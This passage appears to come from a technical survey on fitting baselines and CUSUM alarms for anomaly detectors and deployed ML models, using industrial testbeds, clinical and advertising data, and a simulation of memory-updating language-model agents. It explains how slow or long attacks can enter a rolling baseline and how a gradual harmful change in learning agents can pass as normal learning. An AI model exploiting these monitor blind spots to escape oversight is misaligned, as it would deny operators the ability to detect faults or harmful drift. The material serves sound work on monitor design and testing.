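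A value below 3 means the baseline should stay, and a value above 10 means an update is worth investigating. The researchers chose these limits from GDN's results on the three datasets and kept them for the other twelve pairs of detector and dataset. The screen flagged the four neural networks on SWaT and three of them on WADI. The values for these seven pairs ranged from 62.5 to about 78 million, while the highest value among the other eight was 1.94.

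The updated baseline used the preceding 12 hours of residuals, up to one hour before the readings under test, and moved forward every hour. Before each update, the researchers clipped the most extreme 1% of residuals at either end. They paused updating after any hour in which more than 20% of readings exceeded a high limit, but for no more than 24 updates in a row.

They judged the result by AUC, which here measures how well the energy ranks attack readings above normal ones.

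| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where the screen flags the baseline | 0.809 | 0.805 |

All eight pairs that the screen had not flagged did worse after an update. Of the seven flagged pairs, four improved and three, all on SWaT, got slightly worse. Routinely updating every baseline was therefore hardly better than updating none.

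About 97% of the selective policy's total improvement over never updating comes from the three flagged detectors on WADI, whose AUC rose by 0.335, 0.316 and 0.204. All three gains come from one recording of one testbed. The screen is also computed from the whole test recording, but a plant operator would have to compute it from past data only. Shi and colleagues have not tested such a version.

Moving the alarm limit without changing the baseline mean and covariance is sometimes enough. For NSIBF on SWaT, setting the limit at the 99th percentile of the preceding 12-hour window cut the share of normal readings flagged from 80.3% to 3.3%, and still flagged 71.1% of attack readings. Updating the whole baseline did worse, flagging 4.7% of normal readings and 40.2% of attack readings. For GDN, a full update did better, flagging 1.3% of normal readings and 35.1% of attack readings, compared with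 10.4% and 16.4% when only the limit moved.

Improving the prediction model can also make the baseline less reliable. The researchers added a small trainable component to GDN on HAI, which reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. They then set the limit to flag 1% of normal readings and measured the share of attack readings it caught. The original model caught 67.1%. The improved model caught 50.4% with a baseline fitted to its own residuals, but 72.1% with the original model's baseline. In two of the five test recordings, the newly fitted baseline made normal readings look far more unusual. A model that fits its training data more closely produces smaller residuals there, so ordinary changes later can look large by comparison.

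### How a moving baseline absorbed an attack

One attack in the SWaT data lasted about ten hours and makes up about 70% of the attack readings in this comparison. By the time that attack ends, a 12-hour baseline window ending one hour before the present contains nine hours of it. The attack readings shift the baseline mean and covariance towards the attacked state, so the attack's energy falls and the detector gradually comes to treat the attack as normal.

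| Detector on SWaT | AUC, fixed baseline | AUC, moving baseline | AUC, moving baseline with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

GeCo's detection rate fell the most. With its original baseline, it flagged 68.8% of attack readings and 1.3% of normal ones. With a moving baseline and pauses, it flagged 5.2% of attack readings and 1.2% of normal ones, so someone tracking only false alarms would have seen a slight improvement.

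The pauses restored FuSAGNet's performance and recovered most of the performance GDN had lost, but they did not help TranAD or GeCo. A pause begins only if many readings exceed the limit, so an attack that raises the energy too little to trigger one still enters the baseline.

The limit that controls the pauses is also part of the problem, because a pause freezes only the mean and covariance while the limit keeps moving. The limit is the 99.5th percentile of recent energies. Once a steady attack fills 2.5% of the 12-hour window, or 18 minutes, the highest 0.5% of energies in the window are the top fifth of the attack's readings. After that, no more than about a fifth of the attack readings exceed the limit, and updating can resume. A limit taken from older data would avoid this, but it would be exposed to the drift that the update was supposed to correct.

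The apparent benefit of updating the baseline on SWaT depends almost entirely on this one attack. When Shi and colleagues left it out of the scoring but kept it in the data used to compute the baselines, a moving baseline without pauses raised the AUC of the four neural networks by between 0.125 and 0.328. The moving baseline therefore did correct for drift, and it worsened detection mainly on the longest attack.

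The same applies to a slow fault, such as a sensor that loses its calibration over several days. A baseline fitted to the last 12 hours of data also follows the sensor's drift. A longer window would adapt more slowly to the fault, but also to harmless changes. No window length can separate a fault from a harmless change that develops at the same speed.

### Short batches

The three main datasets come from processes that run continuously. Shi and colleagues also tried the screen on a small batch distillation plant, using recordings with process faults instead of attacks. They shortened the blocks to five minutes and the window to ten. Of the 17 recordings that the screen flagged, an update improved results on five, worsened them on eight and made little difference on four.

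The trial changed both the kind of process and the time scale, so we cannot tell which change caused the failure. In a batch, the mixture being distilled changes throughout, so high energy may be a normal part of the cycle and not a sign of an outdated baseline. The last ten minutes may also be a poor guide to the next ten. Comparing each stage of a batch with the same stage of earlier batches might work better.

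### What the failure means for a cumulative sum

Shi and colleagues judged each reading separately and did not run a CUSUM, but we can work out how one would behave for the four neural networks on SWaT. If a plant has 51 residuals, the sum of their standardised squares averages 51 when the baseline is correct. The lowest level among the four networks was 62.5 times that, so a typical reading would add more than 3,000 to the CUSUM total, even after subtracting an allowance slightly above 51. At any practical threshold, the alarm would come almost immediately and stay on.

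The milder mismatches matter more when choosing a detector, because they barely affect a limit on single readings but can make a CUSUM raise false alarms much more often. GeCo's limit flagged 1.3% of normal readings instead of 1%. An upward shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a single normally distributed residual would have that effect. The same shift cuts the false-alarm interval of the CUSUM in the first table from 938 observations to 415.

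HAI is a stronger example because the screen found nothing wrong with its baselines. A limit meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings from GDN flagged 2.19%. If this were due entirely to a shift in the mean of one normally distributed residual, the shift would be about 0.56 standard deviations. That is more than the usual allowance, and the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 30 observations. But a few bad hours or more frequent extreme values could produce the same percentage, and would affect a CUSUM less evenly. Another way of scoring the same residuals flagged 0.51% of normal readings, close to the intended rate, but caught far fewer attacks.

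The screen's limits are also too loose for a CUSUM. A baseline passes if typical energy is below three times the expected level, but a rise of only 5% in the residuals' variances can make a cumulative sum of their squares climb indefinitely. Running the CUSUM itself on recent normal data is a better check.

GeCo provides some direct evidence that a CUSUM can work on SWaT. Its alarm rule is a CUSUM, and Wolsing and colleagues counted only four false alarms from it. GeCo keeps separate totals of absolute residuals, so this result does not carry over to a sum of squares. It does show that a CUSUM can work despite the plant's drift if the residuals are insensitive to that drift.

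### Earlier signs of drift

Researchers had seen signs of the problem on SWaT years before. In their 2019 study, Kravchik and Shabtai standardised the residuals with the mean and spread from the training period, and separately with those from the test period. The test-period figures gave better results, which led them to suspect that the data had drifted. An operator could not use the test-period figures live, because they depend on readings that have not arrived yet.

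To find the source, Kravchik and Shabtai compared the distribution of each sensor and actuator in the two periods by measuring the area between the cumulative curves. Many of SWaT's readings differed greatly. They concluded that such readings would cause many false alarms and that a detector should leave them out. On WADI, they removed twelve unstable readings out of 126. This makes the baseline more reliable, but the detector cannot detect an attack that affects only the removed readings. They also suggested repeating the comparison during operation and retraining the model when the readings have changed significantly.

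On BATADAL, the simulated water network, all but one of the 43 variables had nearly the same distribution in both periods. This is another reason to doubt that GeCo's lack of false alarms there is good evidence of how it would perform in real plants.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares a simulated chemical process with a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely constructed the disturbances the same way for both and ran eleven detectors at fixed false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the second of four severity levels, classical statistical methods detected every case of six of the seven kinds of disturbance on the simulator. In the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and neural networks had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator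 still tended to rank high in the facility. A simulation may therefore help engineers choose between detectors, but it is a poor guide to how often the chosen one will detect a disturbance. The comparison cannot show whether drift caused the lower detection rates, because the two processes differ in many other ways.

### Retuning after a false alarm

Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020), in *DAICS*, built a detector for plants that change, for example when a larger tank is installed or a replacement valve works differently. They also show that some readings in existing datasets shifted between the training and test data. One conductivity sensor on SWaT stayed between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training but ranged from 168 to 267 in the test. A flow meter on WADI never exceeded 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training but reached 3.3 in the test.

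DAICS predicts the sensor readings with a neural network and lists every combination of actuator states in the normal record (146 for SWaT). It raises an alarm if a combination is not on the list or if the prediction errors for a group of sensors stay above a limit for 30 seconds. A second network adjusts that limit based on recent errors.

After an alarm, a technician decides whether it was false. If it was, DAICS adds the new combination of actuator states to the list, or retrains the last layers of the network for the affected sensors on 32 recent samples. Retraining takes less than a second. The technician has to understand the plant but not the detector. Abdelaty and colleagues contrast this with the early CUSUM detector of Goh and colleagues, where an expert might have to retune the limits by hand.

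| Dataset | False alarms without retuning | False alarms with retuning | False alarms an hour with retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 1,251 | 645 | 6.6 |
| WADI | 684 | 226 | 5.3 |

With retuning, DAICS detected 33 of the 36 attacks on SWaT and 14 of 15 on WADI. But 6.6 false alarms an hour is about 160 a day, and a technician has to check each one. When Abdelaty and colleagues reported only alarms that lasted at least five seconds, false alarms on SWaT fell to about two an hour and DAICS still detected the same 33 attacks. Raising the minimum to 20 seconds reduced false alarms to about one an hour, but DAICS then detected only 28 attacks.

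A technician's verdict protects the baseline better than an automatic pause if the technician can recognise attacks that the alarm statistics do not make obvious. But it also introduces a new way for an attack to become part of the baseline. If a technician who has already dismissed a hundred false alarms that day also dismisses a real attack, DAICS will retrain on it and may not raise an alarm the next time.

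## When the baseline is a validation set

The SWaT baselines failed even though they were recorded at the same plant only days earlier. A validation set usually has more disadvantages as a baseline. A plant's log contains whatever happened, in order, but developers assemble a validation set to measure accuracy, and their choices affect the mean and spread that a monitor calculates from it.

| Property of the validation set | Error in the baseline | Usual result |
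|---|---|---|
| Developers removed poor-quality cases | Mean error and spread too low | False alarms |
| Developers chose the mix of cases | Mean off in either direction | False alarms or missed shifts |
| Cases have no time order | Spread of daily figures too low, correlation invisible | False alarms |
| Cases come from other sites or users | Mean off in either direction, spread too high if sites differ | False alarms or missed shifts |
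| Developers tuned the model on it | Mean error too low | False alarms |

### Selection, order and tuning

Researchers who use industrial plant data also clean their records. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, dropped the hours in which SWaT was warming up. In a medical dataset, cleaning tends to remove the cases that a model gets wrong, such as blurred scans. Suppose 5% of a clinic's scans are blurred, and a model gets 40% of those and 8% of the rest wrong. Its real error rate is 9.6%, but a validation set without blurred scans gives 8%. If the clinic does 100 scans a day, the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations of the daily error rate. This exceeds the usual allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM total climbs from the first day.

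The mix of cases can matter even more. The developers of a cancer detector may put as many cancers as healthy scans in the validation set so that they can measure both kinds of error precisely. A model that flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy scans flags half of that set, but only about a tenth of the scans in a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. If the validation set is the baseline, a two-sided chart of the share flagged would raise a downward alarm at once, and its upward side would miss even a doubling of the share flagged at the clinic.

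Many developers split their data at random, so the validation set contains cases from the same days as the training data. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three models to predict clicks, using data on 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in 2014, then tested them on a random sample from all ten days and on the days after training. For the simplest model, the calibration error on the random sample was 55–62% of the error on the next day. The ratio for the two neural networks varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion. Across all three models and eight later test periods, the random sample gave the lower error in 22 of 24 comparisons.

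Liu's figures also show how much a shuffled set can understate the variation between days. On four successive days, the simplest model's average prediction missed the click rate by −0.44, −0.80, −0.31 and +0.31 percentage points, a standard deviation of about 0.46 points. With more than three million advertisements a day, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. A CUSUM that estimated the spread from shuffled cases would therefore raise an alarm on the first day. The problem is smaller where data are scarce. At 100 cases a day, chance alone gives a 10% error rate a standard deviation of three points, much larger than these daily differences.

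Shuffling the validation set also hides correlation between nearby days. A faulty scanner or a holiday affects several days in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent than the threshold formula predicts. Keeping the cases in time order reveals some of this correlation, but only for the period the data cover. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that predicts which patients will need hospital care. Its developers trained it on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. The paper reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring found a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, which the 2019 data could not have shown.

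Data from other hospitals can move the mean in either direction, and pooling several hospitals can also make the spread too large. If hospitals' average error rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and each hospital's daily rate has a standard deviation of three points around its own average, the pooled figures have a standard deviation of 4.2. A rise of three points at one hospital is then 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1, so the alarm comes later.

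Tuning has a more predictable effect, because it tends to make the measured error rate too low. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists overfitting through repeated use of development and test sets as a known problem. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the same warning about choosing models or alarm thresholds on the final evaluation data. Suppose developers compare ten equally good versions of a model on 1,000 cases and keep the one with the fewest errors. If the true error rate is 10% and the versions err independently, the chosen version's measured rate will be about 1.5 percentage points too low on average. At 100 cases a day, that is half a standard deviation of the daily error rate, enough to cut the average time between false alarms from 938 days to 38. Real versions tend to fail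 on the same cases, so the bias is usually smaller.

Training data make an even more optimistic baseline, because a model normally does better on cases it was trained on. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes using CUSUM to track a model's performance on groups of patients, with the mean and standard deviation taken from training batches. If those batches include cases used to fit the model, ordinary performance on new patients may look like a decline.

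### KAISEN: one alarm rule on simulated cohorts

A monitor can also fail when its baseline comes from the right population but its alarm rule comes from another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated patients across 16 diseases, using three random seeds to generate the data for each disease, for a total of 48 runs. The results describe how the monitor behaves and do not estimate unfairness in any real clinic.

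The monitor tracked a fairness gap between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In each window of 1,200 patients, the researchers compared the share of ill patients that the model flagged in each group, and did the same for healthy patients. The gap was the larger of the two differences.

The first eight windows of each run supplied the baseline mean and standard deviation. After that, the CUSUM subtracted the mean and an allowance of 0.005 from each window's gap and added up the results. Its threshold was 4, 6 or 8 baseline standard deviations, with a minimum of 0.15. At window 20 of 40, the researchers began lowering the model's scores for ill patients in the uninsured and Medicaid group, so the model missed more of them.

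| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, of 48 | Mean delay in windows, for detected shifts | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

This looks like the usual trade-off, but the results for each seed at the middle threshold look quite different.

| Random seed | Shifts detected, of 16 | False alarms |
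|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15 | 0 |
| 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 37 | 16 | 27 |

False alarms came every 21 windows on average, but all of them were in seed 37's cohort, which had one about every seven windows. The other two cohorts had none in 384 windows. Roy and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is mostly in transferring a threshold between cohorts, since the cohort with false alarms had no missed shifts and the cohort with most of the misses had no false alarms. A team that tuned its threshold on patients like seed 11's would be satisfied with it, but the same threshold would miss almost half the shifts in a population like seed 23's and raise frequent false alarms in one like seed 37's.

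The researchers scaled the threshold to the baseline's noise so that it would adapt to each cohort. Seed 23 had the noisiest baseline, with an average standard deviation of 0.054 against 0.048 for seed 11, so its threshold was higher, at 0.33 against 0.29. This scaling limits false alarms when the gap fluctuates more. But a harmful shift doesn't grow with the noise, so the total takes longer to reach the higher threshold. The monitor is therefore least sensitive in the noisiest cohorts, where the shift is already hardest to see.

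But the higher threshold cannot explain most of the misses. In seven runs, all from seed 23, the monitor missed the shift at every setting. At four standard deviations, seed 23's threshold was about 0.22, below the 0.29 at which the monitor detected 15 of seed 11's 16 shifts. The total stayed under 0.22 during the 20 windows after the shift, so the gap must have averaged less than about 0.016 above the baseline mean. Either the shift barely widened the gap in those runs, or the baseline mean was too high.

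The second explanation is plausible because eight windows are a very short baseline. The mean of eight values typically misses the true mean by 0.35 standard deviations, here about 0.018, or more than three times the allowance. In about two runs in five, the baseline mean would be low enough by chance to make the total climb even if the patients had not changed. The estimated standard deviation would also typically be off by about a quarter, which helps explain why the middle threshold ranged from 0.19 to 0.40 across runs.

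If the runs were independent, chance errors would not all fall on one seed. Runs with the same seed probably shared much of their randomness, so the study may be closer to a comparison of three cohorts than of 48. Such a comparison is enough to show that the same alarm rule can behave very differently on similar populations, but not how often this happens.

Every run took its baseline from its own patients, and a baseline from a different cohort could perform worse. The baseline gap averaged 0.190 for seed 37, compared with 0.222 elsewhere. If a team used 0.190 as the mean for a population whose gap is normally 0.222, the CUSUM total would climb by 0.027 per window and pass a threshold of 0.31 after about 12 windows. If the team instead used 0.222 for a population whose gap is normally 0.190, the gap would have to widen by 0.037 before the total began to climb. Roy and colleagues advise teams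 to choose a false-alarm rate in advance, set the threshold on normal data from the population where they will use the model, and repeat this when the population changes.

### Other baselines

Each alternative to a validation set replaces its assumptions with others.

| Baseline | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | Deployment resembles the validation set | A decline from a better level to the validation level |
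| First weeks of deployment | The model works properly in those weeks | Any mismatch present on the first day |
| Rolling window | The recent past was normal | Slow shifts, and lasting shifts older than the window |
| Same season last year | Last year was normal | A decline that was already present a year ago |
| Reweighted validation data | Only the mix of inputs has changed | Growth in a kind of case the model handles badly |
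| Separate baseline for each group | The groups are the relevant ones, with enough data in each | Changes in the size of groups, or in part of a group |

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared several of these directly. Their model predicts from scans whether chemotherapy will eliminate a breast tumour before surgery. They took its outputs for patients from four sources, added artificial shifts, and compared each new batch with a baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They tested each batch separately, without a CUSUM.

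| Baseline | Shifted batches detected | Unshifted batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set from all sites | 90% | 35% |
| The site's own part of the evaluation set | 86% | 14% |
| First batch in deployment | 66% | 20% |
| Evaluation set blended with recent data from the site | 82% | 21% |
| Evaluation set from all sites, with one monitor for their pooled outputs | 55% | 7% |

Using the site's own data cut false alarms by more than half and reduced sensitivity only slightly, even though two of the four sites had baselines of only 11 and 14 patients. A site with no such data can use the blended baseline, which starts as the general evaluation set and gives more weight to the site's recent outputs as long as the test finds no shift. All these figures are averages over settings whose results varied widely.

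The first batch did badly at least partly because it had at most about 20 patients. A baseline of several weeks would be more stable, but the CUSUM could still miss a shift that was present from the start. This experiment could not reveal that weakness because the researchers assumed that the data contained no shift at the start. Suppose a model errs on 10% of validation cases but on 16% of cases at a new hospital, from the first day. If the baseline comes from the first month, 16% counts as normal, and the CUSUM raises no alarm for as long as the model keeps failing at that rate. Plant operators face less of this risk because engineers can usually check that a plant is working before they record the baseline.

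A rolling window avoids an outdated baseline but can come to treat a lasting fault as normal, as it did with the long attack on SWaT. It also fails when conditions alternate. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that estimates a model's normal accuracy from about 1,000 cases before a suspected change. After an abrupt change, the estimate was off by 0.3 percentage points. On a stream where earlier conditions kept returning, it was off by 31 points because the window mixed cases from different conditions.

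The time a window spans can matter more than the number of cases in it. Liu tried to correct the click models with data from the hours just before each test period. Corrections based on the last six hours made calibration worse in about a third of trials, even though each used more than 600,000 advertisements. Twelve hours of data did much better, and a random 5% of that data kept 88% of the gain. But 24 hours of data made calibration worse more often than twelve did. A monitor's baseline depends on similar estimates, so a small sample spread over a representative period is probably better than a large one from a single morning.

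If the pattern repeats every year, the natural reference is the same season a year earlier. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tests this on simulated customers whose activity rises and falls with the seasons. In one test with strong seasons that weakened over time, comparing adjacent periods produced a false alarm in 8.3% of cases, and comparing with the previous year did so in 0.005%. When the seasonal peak gradually moved by four months, the rates were 28.7% and 0.23%. The yearly comparison can be less sensitive, and in one condition it detected 70% of real declines while the adjacent comparison detected 86%. A new model also has no previous year to compare with.

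Separate baselines for groups of users partly solve the problem of a changing mix. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a related approach for chest X-ray models, a CUSUM that adjusts the expected outputs for each patient's age and sex. The adjustment may not account for other differences between patients, such as how ill they are. Some groups are also too small for a precise mean. In the KAISEN data, the median group had 308 patients for testing, but the smallest had only 30. If the model gets equally worse for two groups, the gap between them stays the same, so a team also needs to monitor each group's error rate.

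### Reweighting the validation data

A validation set can remain useful when the mix of cases changes. If a clinic's patients are younger than those in the set, the monitor can give more weight to the young validation patients. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) built a monitor on this idea in *WATCH*, using what they call weighted conformal test martingales.

The monitor scores how badly the model did on each labelled case, for example by taking the absolute residual. For each new case, it computes p, the share of cases, including the new one, that have a larger score, breaking ties at random. If the new cases resemble the validation cases, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model is doing worse, small values of p become more common.

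An imaginary gambler bets on this, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues. A single bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε (p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small values, +1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The factor averages 1 while nothing has changed, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. Prinster and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees an average false-alarm interval instead.

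The weight of a validation case is

w(x) = how common inputs like x are now / how common they were in the validation set.

Suppose 20% of the validation patients were young, but 80% of the clinic's patients are young. Young validation patients then get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and older ones 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If 5% of the young validation patients and 30% of the older ones had larger residuals than a new patient, the unweighted p is about 0.25 and the weighted p about 0.10. The weighted p is the right one for this clinic, but it is less precise, because 1,000 validation cases with these weights are equivalent to only about 310 equally weighted ones.

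In practice, the ratio has to be estimated, using a classifier trained to tell validation inputs from new ones. The weights stay equal until a second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, detects a change. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. If both do, the new inputs are probably too unlike the validation set for reweighting to correct the difference.

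The researchers introduced a harmless shift in the inputs of medical-expenditure data after 500 of 3,000 cases. An unweighted monitor raised a false alarm on average, but the weighted one did not. In an image experiment, they increased the severity of a brightness distortion and the share of distorted images. The weighted monitor raised no alarm under mild or moderate distortion, but did when 70% of the images had the most severe kind.

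They also changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets. With a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the weighted monitor needed about 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change, while a method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the correct answer needed 537, 603 and 803. When both methods instead had a false-alarm interval of 20,000 cases, the advantage was much smaller, with delays of 102, 156 and 143 cases for the weighted monitor and 111, 154 and 193 for the other method.

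The guarantee depends on correct weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and answers. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding the condition that the order of past cases must give no information about the next case beyond what the cases themselves give. Independent cases meet this condition, so the correction doesn't affect their experiments. A stream in which bad days come in runs fails to meet it. The method also needs the correct answer for each new case.

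Reweighting can also conceal harm. If a hospital starts to receive many more patients of a kind that the model handles badly, the reweighted baseline includes a higher expected error rate, so the CUSUM does not flag the extra errors. More patients receive wrong predictions, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of patient. A separate limit on the overall error rate would catch this.

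### A comparison before monitoring starts

Before switching the monitor on, a team can find a mismatch present from the first day by comparing the validation set with data from the first few weeks of deployment. The comparison can test whether the data differ and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, which Dolin and colleagues treat as separate questions.

The first question needs no labels. For single features and model outputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a reasonable default, and Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test where rare, extreme values matter. Another option is to train a classifier to tell validation cases from deployment cases. In Singh's experiments, this method raised almost no false alarms with 250 or more records, but it detected even the larger shifts on at most 46% of days, so a negative result is weak evidence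 of a match. Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can flag differences too small to matter in practice. With 100,000 records on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will flag a gap of 0.6 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions.

None of these tests shows whether the model still gives correct answers, so the team has to label a random sample of early cases. If the true error rate is 15%, a sample of 400 will typically give an estimate between 13% and 17%, which is enough to distinguish it from a validation rate of 10%. But 400 cases are too few to set the mean of a sensitive CUSUM. For a chart of 100 cases a day, an error of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean is only 0.3 percentage points, and estimating the rate that precisely takes about 10,000 labelled cases.

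Early deployment also shows how much the daily figures vary and how they are correlated, which a shuffled validation set does not. If daily error rates over a month vary twice as much as chance predicts, the team should use the larger spread. A sensible compromise is to keep the validation error rate as the standard for the model and take the spread from deployment. The monitor will then raise an early alarm if the model starts out with a higher error rate than it had in validation, which a baseline taken wholly from deployment would hide.

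The comparison cannot show which dataset is more typical or whether a match will last, and a few weeks may fall in an unusual season.

### Systems whose normal behaviour changes by design

Some systems should change their behavior after launch. An assistant that remembers past conversations, or an agent that updates its own notes, changes its answers as it learns. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five such agents, each a language model with a database of remembered answers. The agents asked one another 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 of them never changed, and those to the other ten changed from time to time.

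Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, but their behaviour kept shifting. The researchers summarised the whole group at each step as one number, computed from how similar the agents' answers were, and set alarm limits around that number's mean.

The chart raised repeated alarms in response to ordinary learning when its limits came from steps 100 to 300, but stayed mostly quiet when they came from the latest 200 steps. However, Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, a chart with such rolling limits can detect a lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. After that, alarms are no more likely than if the shift had never happened. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same limitation, because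 it accumulates evidence of the shift only while the shift is entering the window. Fixing the baseline causes a different problem, since the CUSUM then accumulates the changes caused by legitimate learning.

A harmful change that develops slowly enough can therefore be mistaken for learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can detect every harmful change without also flagging some legitimate ones. Their chart computed each point from the whole simulation's data, so it would need changes before it could run live.

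A designer can partly avoid the dilemma by monitoring something that learning should not change. In the simulation, accuracy on the 40 fixed questions stayed nearly perfect whether or not the agents updated their memories, so a CUSUM of errors on those questions could keep a fixed baseline without raising alarms when the agents learn. It would provide little information about the ten changing questions. To monitor those, someone would have to keep the list of correct answers up to date.

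## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The formulas and baselines above give a monitor's expected time between false alarms and its expected detection delay. A team can check both on recorded data before relying on the alarms.

### A test on recorded data

The team first fits the prediction model, the baseline, the allowance and the threshold on one healthy period. It then freezes these settings, along with the rules for scoring the test, such as how soon after a change an alarm must come to count as a detection.

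The next step is to run the monitor on a later healthy period, where every alarm is false. A random sample from the first period can't replace this test, because it cannot contain later drift, such as the drift Shi and colleagues found on SWaT. Someone also has to confirm that the later period was healthy, for example from maintenance records or a labelled sample of cases.

If the team changes the threshold after seeing these alarms, it has used the later period for fitting and needs a third period for testing. Published research does not always separate fitting data from test data. In *TAB*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 studies of anomaly detection and described methods that take their validation data from the test set.

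To measure detection delay, the team copies the later recording and adds changes of known size at known times. For example, if a classifier normally gets 10% of cases wrong, turning one in 30 of its correct answers into an error raises its error rate to 13%.

In a plant, the test changes should be added to the raw readings, not the residuals. Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level from the previous reading and the flows. If the sensor starts reading five centimetres too high, the first residual is five centimetres. The next prediction starts from the false reading, so later residuals return to normal. Adding five centimetres to every residual would simulate a lasting signal that the detector would never receive.

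The changes should also start at many different times. A CUSUM total that is already high when a change begins will reach the threshold sooner than one at zero. A fault at night may look different from the same fault during the day.

A monitor with frequent false alarms will detect some changes by luck. If false alarms come every 100 days on average, about 45% of 60-day periods contain at least one even when nothing has changed. The team should therefore also run the monitor on the same periods without the added changes and compare how many periods contain an alarm in each case.

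### Delays and missed changes

The average detection delay is misleading unless it is reported with the share of changes that the monitor missed. A team might test a monitor by adding ten faults of different sizes and watching for 60 days after each.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Delays for detected faults, in days | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30, 40 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Faults detected, of 10 | 10 | 4 |
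| Average delay for detected faults | 14 days | 6.5 days |
| Average delay, counting each miss as 60 days | 14 days | 38.6 days |

The higher threshold takes two days longer to detect each fault it catches, but its average delay is less than half that of the lower threshold because it misses the faults that are slow to detect, and the average excludes them. The delays of one and a half to three windows in the KAISEN study also exclude between seven and ten missed shifts.

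Counting each miss as a delay of the full 60 days removes most of this distortion, although the true delay for those faults is longer. Another option is the median over all ten faults, which is nine days for the lower threshold and more than 60 for the higher one.

### False-alarm intervals from runs without an alarm

A good monitor rarely gives a false alarm, so most test runs end without one. Suppose a team runs a monitor for up to 60 healthy days at each of 20 clinics and stops each run at its first alarm. Three runs end with an alarm, on days 12, 35 and 50, and the other 17 reach day 60. The total observation time is 12 + 35 + 50 + 17 × 60 = 1,117 days.

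| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time to an alarm in the three runs that had one | 32 days |
| Average length of all 20 runs | 56 days |
| Total observation time divided by the number of alarms | 372 days |

The first calculation leaves out the 17 clinics where the monitor did best. The second counts the end of a run as an alarm, so it can never give more than 60 days. The third is correct if the chance of a false alarm is about the same every day, which is nearly true for a CUSUM after the first few observations. Alarms are rarer during those first few observations, so very short runs make the interval look slightly too long.

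With only three alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between alarms runs from about 130 to 1,800 days. If there had been no alarms in 1,200 days, the team could say with 95% confidence only that the average is at least 400 days, a third of the observation time. Confirming an average of at least 938 days, the figure for an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, takes about 2,800 days of monitoring without an alarm, which is almost eight years at one clinic or 140 days across 20 clinics.

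Pooling assumes that the clinics are alike. If all three alarms came from one clinic, as all the false alarms in KAISEN's middle setting came from one cohort, the average would be too low for that clinic and too high for the others. The team should therefore also list the alarms by clinic.

### How random scores came to look excellent

Researchers who test plant detectors usually want one number for each, and the most common is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flagged:

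F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Before scoring a detector, many researchers apply a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, they count every reading in that attack as flagged. They reason that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, of which 1,000 belong to a single attack, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It flags about 10 readings during the attack and 90 outside it.

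| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
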